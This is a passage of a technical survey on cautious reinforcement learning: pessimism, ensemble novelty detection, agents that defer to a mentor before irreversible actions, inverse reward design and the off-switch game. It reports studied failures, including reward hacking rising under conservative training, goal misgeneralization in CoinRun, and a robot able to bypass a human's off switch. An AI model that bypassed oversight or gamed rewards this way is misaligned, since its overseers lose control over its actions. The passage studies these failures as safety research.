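Suppose an unfamiliar action makes up 10% of the records and a familiar one makes up the other 90%. The unfamiliar action seems to be worth 7 and the familiar one 5, so the policy chooses the unfamiliar action 90% of the time. If λ is 0.5, the unfamiliar action's estimated value falls to 7 − 0.5 × 8 = 3 and the familiar action's rises to about 5.4, so the agent now prefers the familiar action.

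Conservative Q-learning doesn't underestimate everything, since it gives the familiar action a higher value than the ordinary estimate. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough penalty, it underestimates the *average* value of the policy's actions. In their experiments, it often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods. On several sets of records made by people, it was the only method that did better than simple imitation.

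### How well disagreement detects novelty

MOReL and many later methods depend on the assumption that separately trained networks tend to disagree where they lack information and agree where they have enough. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

The networks in an ensemble often disagree more about what their training records don't cover. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble on records of only one of two options, and the networks disagreed about ten times as much on the other option. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), prediction errors outside the records usually go together with this kind of uncertainty. *Post-Hoc Robustness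 for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses MOReL's approach of cutting off a model's predictions where the networks disagree. Without the cut-off, its policy did worse than the baseline.

*UNIQ* (2026) describes ensembles favourably but notes that the scale of their disagreement depends on the task. A disagreement of 0.3 might signal novelty for a walking robot but not for a robot arm, so the designer has to calibrate the novelty threshold for each task.

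Calibration can't help if the networks are confidently wrong together. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found this with expert recordings of a simulated hopping robot. The recordings covered such a narrow range of behavior that the networks became overconfident, and how much they disagreed did not reliably indicate what lay outside the data. This is worrying because many organizations would train an agent on the logs of their most competent staff, who rarely get into trouble and so leave few records of it.

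In *Beyond Penalization* (2026), an ensemble of five networks flagged an action when the networks disagreed about its result more than they did for 99% of the training data. It flagged fewer than 5% of actions. The paper suggests that the model may have generalized well to moderately unfamiliar actions, or that five networks may be too few to reveal its uncertainty. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that ensembles only partly correct the overconfidence of neural networks.

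An ensemble resembles an enumeration learner with only a few hypotheses. Its members agree when the data determine the answer, but also when they share a mistake. Five networks trained on the tank photographs could all learn to measure brightness, because brightness is the easiest pattern to find. They would then agree on the wrong answer for an American tank in sunshine.

### When caution preserves bad habits

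An agent that avoids the unfamiliar ends up behaving like whoever produced its training data, which is only good if they did the job well. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert recordings with random behaviour in two simulated walking and running tasks. Conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random behaviour grew.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple case in which an agent chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The records cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the agent always plays that machine, however good the other one is. A Bayesian agent, which averages over the possibilities instead of planning for the worst, briefly tries the other machine and then keeps playing whichever seems better.

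Suppose the agent tries the unfamiliar machine ten times and then judges it correctly. If that machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent wins about 90 times instead of 50. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times. By experimenting, the agent risks about four wins for a possible gain of about 40.

On 33 benchmark datasets, Ni and colleagues' Bayesian method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. It did best when the data were of low quality, or of medium quality with moderate coverage. The method still uses disagreement to set how far ahead the model is trusted, but doesn't penalize the agent for it. These results count against pessimism as a universal rule. They provide little evidence about irreversible mistakes, since an agent that loses a few plays on one slot machine can still play the other.

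Caution during offline training may also fail to last. Models often continue to learn after that stage, and researchers have generally assumed that more conservative offline training makes their later behaviour safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that, in language models trained to reason, more conservative offline training instead increased reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

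Another approach is to vary the level of caution. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies ranging from optimistic to pessimistic and chooses among them according to the state. This could let an agent explore where mistakes do little harm. However, according to the paper, the predicted rewards and uncertainties behind these policies may be inaccurate far from the data.

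### Planning for the worst plausible world

These methods work best where similar states recur. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent for worlds where the same situation may never occur twice. The agent has a list of world-models, which can be infinite. Each model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history of events, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent assigns every model a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

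A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β. For every possible policy, it finds the lowest expected reward among those models. It then follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, it picks the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over ν in *M*(β) of *V*(π, ν),

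where *M*(β) is the set of top models and *V*(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent has three models and two options, a routine action and a novel one.

| | Model A (probability 0.7) | Model B (0.2) | Model C (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Novel action | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 |

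An agent that maximized expected value would choose the novel action, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.65. With β = 0.85, model A's probability of 0.7 is too low, so the agent adds model B, for a total probability of 0.9. The worst value of the novel action is now 0.1, so the agent chooses the routine. With β = 0.6, model A is enough by itself, and the agent chooses the novel action for its value of 0.9. The agent's choice changes at β = 0.7. From β = 0.9 upwards, the agent also includes model C, in which the novel action is worth nothing.

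Cohen and Hutter adapted the design from an earlier optimistic agent that used the *best* value among its models. That agent would choose the novel action at any of these settings.

The agent is pessimistic about which model is true, but within each model it averages over chance outcomes. If model A predicts that the novel action gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, the action's value under A is 0.9, even though the worst possible reward is 0.

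A pessimistic agent that avoids novel actions never learns whether they work, so Cohen and Hutter added a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor in proportion to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

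Suppose β is 0.85, the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel action. The agent draws model A with probability 0.7. In that model the mentor would get 0.3 more than the routine's 0.6, and the margin is smaller than 0.3 with probability 0.15. The agent therefore defers about 10% of the time. If the mentor then takes the novel action and the result is ten times as likely under A as under B or C, the probability of A rises to 0.96, and the agent will then take the novel action by itself. Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls towards zero.

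### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result is the **Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem**. For any event that has never happened, such as deleting a table that a running program needs, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it approaches zero as β approaches 1. The mentor may still cause it. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, or even be able to recognize it when it happens. But a computer must be able to determine, within certain limits on time and memory, whether a given history and action would count as the event.

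The proof constructs a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts a reward of zero forever. Because the event has never happened, no evidence can favour either model, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

If the twin's probability is greater than 1 − β, the twin must be among the agent's top models, because the models left out have a combined probability below 1 − β. Any policy that immediately causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses an option with a worst-case value above zero if it can find one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

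Misleading evidence might still push the twin out of the set by lowering the probability of the true model, and the twin's with it. A theorem about fair bets limits this risk: the probability that the true model ever falls to a tenth of its starting probability is at most one in ten, and likewise for any other fraction. If the twin starts with probability *w*, it follows that the agent ever causes the event for the first time with a probability of at most

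(1 − β)/*w*.

The required β can be extremely close to 1. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of one in a thousand and the twin is a thousand times less likely, so that *w* is one in a million. To keep the risk of causing the event below 1%, β must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, until the evidence strongly favoured the true model. If this raised its probability to 0.5, the twin's would rise to 0.0005, and a β of 0.999995 would be enough. But more observation can't narrow the thousandfold gap between the two models, because both give the same probabilities to everything that has happened so far.

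The theorem applies to good and trivial events as well as bad ones. For example, the agent's thousandth action is unprecedented whatever it is, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would let the mentor take it. A corollary, which Cohen and Hutter call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", is that such an agent probably never takes an action the mentor would never take.

The agent can still behave differently from the mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. At any level of pessimism, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer judging whether the choices came from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will eventually be 99% sure that they didn't come from the fair coin, which would rarely happen if the mentor made them all.

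For a sufficiently pessimistic agent, the precedent theorem then implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. The agent can bring about a situation that the mentor alone would probably never have reached, and the mentor can then take the last step. The guarantee would help prevent a catastrophe only if the mentor could be trusted in that unusual situation too.

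### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof relies on the realizability assumption that the true world-model is on the agent's list. To meet it, Cohen and Hutter propose a very long list of all the world-models a computer could simulate, including probabilistic ones, which would contain the truth under almost any view of physics. However, working out the probabilities for a list that long is infeasible. They acknowledge that the agent is tractable only when the models are very simple, but hope that practical approximations will keep some of its safety.

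An ensemble of networks with ordinary training would only partly provide such an approximation. An agent could plan for the worst case among five networks as easily as among five world-models, but the proof depends on pessimistic copies of world-models that predict zero reward forever after an untried action, and nothing in the records would teach a network to predict that. MOReL builds in that prediction with its HALT state, but only for actions that the agent has already labelled as unknown, whereas the agent in the theorem doesn't need to detect novelty.

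Extreme pessimism can also do more harm than good. García and Fernández describe experiments that Chris Gaskett published in 2003, in which an agent's movements near a cliff sometimes went wrong. The agent learned to expect the worst possible outcome of every action and never reached its goal. Gaskett also tried a compromise in which the agent weighted the best and worst next actions equally. This agent was about as pessimistic as the first but sometimes reached the goal.

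Planning for the worst outcome is sometimes reasonable. In a 1994 example by Matthias Heger, also in the survey, one policy earns 311 on average but could earn as little as 44, while another always earns 310. These figures leave out a small later reward that is the same for both policies. Giving up one point on average to avoid a possible shortfall of 266 makes sense when such a shortfall would be unacceptable. Planning for the worst was a problem near the cliff because every useful route carried some risk of a fall, and the agent treated even a small risk as a certainty.

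Gaskett's result isn't direct evidence against Cohen and Hutter's design, because his agent was pessimistic about chance outcomes, while theirs averages over them within each model. If all of their agent's top models put the risk of slipping at one in a thousand, the agent would use that figure and probably walk to the goal.

It could still become useless in a similar way if β were high enough to include a model in which every route ended in disaster. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent would then defer to its mentor, and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, though their result sets no limit on how long this takes. They also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. This argument is informal, and the safety guarantee in the example above required a β of 0.999995. At that setting,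 the agent couldn't rely on a pattern that was 99% certain, because its set would still include models without the pattern.

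## Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

A pessimistic agent needs at least one option whose worst case is tolerable, and it doesn't always have one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest such case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to a state with a high reward at every later step, the other to a state with a low reward at every later step, and the agent can't leave either state. Pessimism doesn't help, because both actions have the same worst case. Trying one would show which is which, but the agent could no longer switch.

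Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 and the run lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that always takes the first action does perfectly in one version of this world and loses 999 in the version with the actions swapped. An agent that tosses a coin loses about 500 on average in both. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that every algorithm must have regret proportional to the length of the run in at least one of them. Kosoy calls a state like Hell a **trap**.

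### How most guarantees avoid the problem

A typical guarantee in reinforcement learning is that regret is sublinear, meaning the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. No algorithm can achieve this in both versions of Heaven or Hell, so proofs of sublinear regret have to exclude such worlds.

Many proofs, including Brafman and Tennenholtz's for Rmax, assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which means it can always undo a mistake. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the counterexample of a robot that descends a steep slope and may be unable to climb back. Other proofs assume that the agent returns to its starting state after each episode, which is realistic for a video game but not for a car that has crashed.

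A less obvious method redefines regret to compare the agent only with the best policy starting from the agent's present state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, because nothing it could do there would be better. Kosoy adds that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for broad classes of worlds never stop exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

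Designers can also tell the agent beforehand which actions are catastrophic, or give it a policy already known to be safe. But people often can't write down everything they know about a job. They may still recognize a bad action before it happens, so a mentor can supply that knowledge one case at a time. The agent then has to decide which cases to bring to the mentor.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

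Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, began with an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or consults the mentor, in which case the mentor's action takes effect. (They call this asking for help, but under the definitions given earlier it is deferring.)

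Each action's payoff is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs, whereas most learning theory adds payoffs up. For example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions with a payoff of 0.999 each has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. An agent with 999 payoffs of 1 and a single payoff of 0 has the same average payoff but is certain to cause a catastrophe.

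Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor would avoid disaster throughout a run with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as runs get longer, even though a longer run has more opportunities for disaster. This is possible because the designer tells the agent the length of the run in advance, and an agent with a longer run ahead is more careful from the first step.

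The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from what the mentor does. After a risky action that happened to turn out well, it could know only that no catastrophe occurred, not whether the risk had been 1% or 60%.

To apply the mentor's actions to new situations, the agent needs some connection between one situation and another. Plaut and colleagues assume **local generalization**, which means that advice for a similar case is nearly as good as advice for the case at hand. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action in situation *x*, and let μ(*x*, *a*) be the payoff of action *a* there. The assumption is that for any two situations *x* and *x*′,

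|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

for some fixed number *L*. If *L* is 0.01 and two database tables are 0.2 apart, then treating the first table as the mentor treated the second adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on how distance is measured. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would violate the assumption, and a better one would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to tell how far the present case is from the nearest relevant one in its records, though it doesn't need to know this better description or the value of *L*. Judging that distance can be hard. Two deletion commands that differ by one character are close together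 as text, but one might delete a temporary folder and the other the whole disk.

### Why the mentor's policy can't be too complicated

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent consults its mentor on a shrinking share of steps as runs get longer, there are worlds in which its regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the agent is almost certain to cause one.

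In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right there, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Both actions are perfectly safe at the edges of a section, but the wrong one becomes riskier towards the middle, as fast as *L* allows.

Suppose a run has a million steps, the agent can consult the mentor 1,000 times, and *L* is 1. The proof then divides the run into about 31,600 sections. The agent can get advice in at most 1,000 of them and has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 484,000 times. Each wrong action adds at most about one in 63,000 to the risk, and half that on average. Together, these risks leave the agent with about a 2% chance of getting through the run.

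The number of sections must be neither too small nor too large. With 1,000 or fewer, the agent could consult the mentor in every section. With a million, each mistake would reduce the chance of survival so little that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

This world is hard to learn because the mentor's policy gets more complicated as the run gets longer. Real mentors presumably follow rules of limited complexity, and the result is much better when they do.

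### Consulting the mentor when nothing similar is on record

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm combines a standard method for learning from advice with a check for unfamiliar situations.

1. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies, each of which is a guess about what the mentor would do in every situation. All of them have equal weight.
2. At each step, with a small fixed probability, the agent consults the mentor whatever the situation. It then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
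3. On other steps, the agent picks a candidate at random, with heavier candidates more likely, and notes the action it proposes.
4. The agent searches its records for the most similar situation in which it found itself on unfamiliar ground and the mentor took *that same action*.
5. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it consults the mentor and adds the situation and the mentor's action to its records.

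The condition in step 4 matters when, for example, the agent proposes to delete a table and the mentor once archived a nearly identical one. The agent has seen this kind of table before, but it has no precedent for deleting one, so it asks the mentor.

Steps 2 and 3 limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and steps 4 and 5 limit how much harm each departure can do. If the agent departs 500 times and each departure adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.5 percentage points. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent's records are empty, so it consults the mentor at the first step and goes to Heaven.

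The proof works under either of two conditions. The first is that the mentor's possible policies have a finite **Littlestone dimension**, which is the number of mistakes the best learner might make in Littlestone's mistake-bound model. In this case, an adversary can choose the situations freely. The second is that the policies have a finite VC dimension and the situations are "smooth", meaning that an adversary can make some kinds of situation more common than usual only up to a fixed multiple. If the multiple is ten, situations that normally make up 1% of cases can make up at most 10%.

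The temperature rule that KWIK learners could not learn shows why the second condition is useful. Its VC dimension is only 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite. Smoothness makes the rule learnable because the adversary can't keep choosing temperatures from a smaller and smaller gap between those known to be safe and those known to be unsafe.

Under either condition, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent consults the mentor approach zero as runs get longer. If a single number describes each situation, a run of a million steps has a regret of about 0.01 and about 100,000 consultations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

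### Earning reward as well

An agent that only avoids catastrophe can be useless. The model also treats the sequence of situations as given and compares the agent with how the mentor would have done in the *agent's* situations, so it can't penalize an agent for getting into a worse position than the mentor would have. Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell removed both limitations in 2025. In their extended model, actions affect which states come next, some changes are permanent, and the number of possible states is unlimited. Regret is the difference between the total reward the mentor would earn and the total reward the agent earns when both start from the same state and act separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly the full length of the run.

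The derivation has three stages. The first takes a learner that gets feedback at every step and makes it consult the mentor only at random steps. The second adds the check for unfamiliar situations, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. The third, which leaves the algorithm unchanged, is a proof that any agent with a general enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

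The last step works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so they can't influence its actions. The agent's guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including definitions chosen after the run. The proof uses a definition based on where the agent's actions lead, which implies that the agent visits each state with nearly the same probability as the mentor would. The agent also mostly does what the mentor would do in those states, so its reward is similar. For a run of *T* steps, the lost reward is at most *T* + 1 times the regret about catastrophe.

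If *n* numbers describe each state, both the lost reward and the number of consultations grow as

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)).

This is sublinear for every *n*, but only just when *n* is large. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state (*n*) | Lost reward, and also consultations, in a million steps | Steps before consultations fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
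| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

If ten numbers describe each situation, the agent would consult its mentor on about half of its first million steps. Even an agent that had taken a million steps a second since the Big Bang, fewer than 10²⁴ in total, would not have reduced that share to 1%. Ten numbers is not many, since describing a database table's size, age, owner and recent use already takes four.

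This is because the agent needs a precedent near every state it might meet. Ten evenly spaced precedents can cover a line at intervals of a tenth of its length, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes ten billion. Irreversibility probably isn't the cause, since according to Plaut and colleagues, a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko for worlds where every mistake is recoverable has the same exponent. These figures are also upper limits on what the algorithm needs in the worst case, and an agent that started with a large set of records wouldn't have to build its coverage from nothing. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

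### An advisor who is safe but not very good

Kosoy's earlier agent also hands decisions to an advisor, but it reasons from a finite list of hypotheses, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent reasons from its world-models. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The sets of states and actions are also finite.

The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before every action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under *every* hypothesis it still considers. If so, it acts; otherwise, it delegates the decision to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

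This check relies on Kosoy's requirement that the advisor be "sane". A sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action she might take is safe. In every state, she also has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. Suppose that under two of the agent's hypotheses the database administrator sometimes drops tables that look unused, and under a third she never does. The agent delegates to her until it has ruled out the third hypothesis. If she drops such a table, this rules out that hypothesis immediately, and the agent can then drop similar tables without delegating.

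Kosoy's agent would approach the best possible reward even with a sane advisor who takes the best action only one time in twenty, as long as the other nineteen actions aren't fatal. Plaut and colleagues' agent only approaches its mentor's reward. Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor because it uses her to find out what is safe and works out for itself what is best, which it can do because its hypotheses include a full description of the world.

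Kosoy measures the length of a run by how far ahead the agent plans. Regret grows as this horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. However, the constants grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, they multiply both figures by at least 1,000, and the limit on regret then exceeds the most the agent could lose. That limit becomes informative only for horizons above about a trillion steps.

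### What the mentor has to be like

These theorems all assume that the agent can reach its mentor at any step, including the first. An agent that can't faces the Heaven or Hell problem again unless it has a safe default action. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents without a mentor might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, the way a person is more careful after getting food poisoning, but their model doesn't cover this kind of learning.

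The mentor also has to be safe enough, because the guarantees compare the agent with the mentor. A mentor whose actions are each 99.99% safe has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps safely, and an agent that matched this perfectly would still have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid an application altogether if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe. Kosoy's agent needs an advisor who never takes a fatal action, because the agent treats anything the advisor might do as safe.

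Learning from a bad expert can be worse than learning without one. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated learners that updated their beliefs by watching an expert. When the expert was mistaken and nearly always chose a wrong action at random, the learners gained nothing. When the expert often enough acted as though in a different world, the learners came to believe in that world and had higher regret than if they had never watched.

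Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the same state always gets the same answer. Real mentors change their minds, and a company may have two administrators with different standards. The agent's list of candidate policies may then contain none that fits all the answers, in which case the proof no longer limits how often the agent departs from its mentor. Answers can also become outdated. If the mentor approved deleting a table in March and a new program has used such tables since June, the March record still makes the deletion look familiar. For the theorem to apply, the state description would have to include the new program.

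Finally, the mentor has to answer in time. The theorems assume that nothing changes while the agent waits for an answer. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robots, defines a "recoverability horizon", the last moment at which an intervention can still save the task. This horizon depends on the kind of help available as well as the robot's state, so one intervention might still work when another no longer can. If a mentor needs 30 seconds to reply and the horizon is 10 seconds away, it is already too late to ask. The theorems also don't account for a mentor whose answers get worse as requests pile up.

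### When trained agents ask

The theorems also assume that the agent measures unfamiliarity perfectly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a trained agent can tell that it needs help, using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training the coin is always at the far right of the level, so agents learn to run to the right. When the coin is somewhere else, they jump over it and keep going. This is **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use. The tank classifier that measured brightness had a similar fault.

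A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, served as the expert. On 1,000 levels, the first agent could let the expert choose its next action whenever a signal of its uncertainty crossed a threshold. Five of the signals came from the probabilities the agent assigned to its possible actions. With any of these five, the agent reached the coin more often than without help, even when it rarely asked.

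But the agent mostly asked too late. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, and usually waited until it had reached the right-hand wall, where the coin should have been. Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector of unusual images, which did better. But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, did much better than the five signals and about as well as the best detector, probably because many of its requests came early in the level, before it had passed the coin.

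To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which a real designer couldn't do. Both did better than the expert playing alone. The controller given the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other, given only the first agent's internal representation of the screen, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

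The likely explanation is that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. In training, the agent could get every reward by going right, so it didn't need the coin's position. This is a serious problem for any method that looks for novelty in an agent's own representation, including a distance measure like the one in Plaut and colleagues' theorem. If the representation leaves out the feature that has changed, a dangerous situation is at distance zero from a safe one.

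*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments: three sets of grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. At each step, either a novice or an expert is in control, and the novice can take control back. Each step under expert control incurs a penalty, and the scores combine results for several penalty sizes. The novice trains without an expert and has access to one only during testing, when the tasks are also unfamiliar.

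That makes it hard to choose a threshold in advance, so Danesh and colleagues simulated the novice and expert on the training tasks. They used a deliberately undertrained copy of the novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert. Methods tuned this way gave the best result in 14 of the 19 environments.

They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 environments, a controller trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better than the best ordinary method. Better tuning hardly closed this gap, which suggests that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule for when to hand over. As in CoinRun, the controllers usually did better when they could see the raw scene, in this case in 15 of 19 environments.

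A threshold on uncertainty also doesn't account for whether the expert could help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Calibration Is Not Control*, using language-model agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Two agents might both have an estimated 82% risk of failure, but one should hand over to the expert because it needs a hint, while the other should quit because it has already made the task impossible.

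Zhang and colleagues replayed each task to the same point several times and tried continuing, handing over and quitting. Among cases with an estimated risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the risk score couldn't distinguish between them. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions. Training the same kind of model, with the same inputs, to predict how well the task would go after a handover instead of whether the agent would fail reduced regret from 0.51 to 0.09.

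A controller trained on such outcomes handled 300 new tasks, with the stronger model GPT-5.4 as the expert. It handed over to the expert 35% of the time and succeeded on 45% of tasks, while a controller that reacted to the risk of failure handed over 48% of the time and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, by Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), robots similarly learned when to alert a supervisor from how useful past interventions had been. In simulations and a study with real users, the robots raised fewer unnecessary alerts and gave novice supervisors better support, without making experts perform worse.

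None of these experiments included a mistake that lasted beyond the task. CoinRun starts a new level after every failure, and Danesh and colleagues list their reliance on separate episodes as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues' method must also return the environment to an earlier state during training, so that it can compare the outcomes with and without help. To make that comparison for a command that destroys a live database, a designer would have to use a copy of the database.

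## Uncertainty about the goal as a reason to defer

A mentor can help an agent that doesn't know which actions are safe. People also know what they want done, which an agent may not know. A coding agent might correctly predict that a command will delete 400 tables and still not know whether anyone wants them deleted. The pessimistic agents described earlier doubt their models of the world, but not the reward they receive.

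Uncertainty about the goal doesn't always change what an agent does. If an archive is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing to its owner, an agent that maximizes expected value treats it as if it were certainly worth 50. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this holds only if the agent can't learn more about the goal. If it can, it has a reason to do so before acting.

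### The written reward as evidence

Reinforcement learners usually treat the reward function their designers write as the definition of success. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating it as evidence of what the designers want. In their example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes the reward with only dirt and grass in mind, so it doesn't mention lava. If the robot later comes across lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

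Inverse reward design works out which goals could have led Alice to write this reward. It assumes that she chose one that produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind, so that

*P*(written reward | true goal) is proportional to exp(β × *V*).

Here *V* is how well a robot following the written reward would do on Alice's maps, judged by the true goal, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible goal. A goal that favours grass over dirt becomes unlikely, because a robot following Alice's reward would score poorly under that goal on her maps. But those maps contain no lava, so *V* is the same whether crossing lava is worth −20, 0 or 20 points. If these three possibilities were equally likely at the start, they still are.

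Rob also needs to use this uncertainty cautiously. The average of −20, 0 and 20 is 0, so a robot that maximized expected reward would cross the lava to save time worth two points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the robot plan for the worst of a sample of possible goals, much as a pessimistic agent plans for the worst plausible world-model. Under the worst of these goals, crossing scores 18 points less than the detour, so Rob goes around.

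"Worst" also needs a point of comparison. If staying put scores zero under every goal, the robot tends to default to it when the goals disagree. In a preliminary test, assigning zero to typical behaviour on Alice's maps worked better, probably because the new maps usually allowed a similar route.

In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no lava sensor and had to rely on 50 raw measurements of each square. The task was much harder when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

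The method has two limits. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer follow-up questions. The list of possible goals must also include a reasonable approximation to the true one, which is the same realizability problem applied to goals.

### The off-switch game

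The off-switch game models whether an agent that is unsure of the goal would let someone stop it. A robot that aims to do what is best for a person is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the off switch she controls, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The gain of 4 is the expected harm she prevents.

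Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

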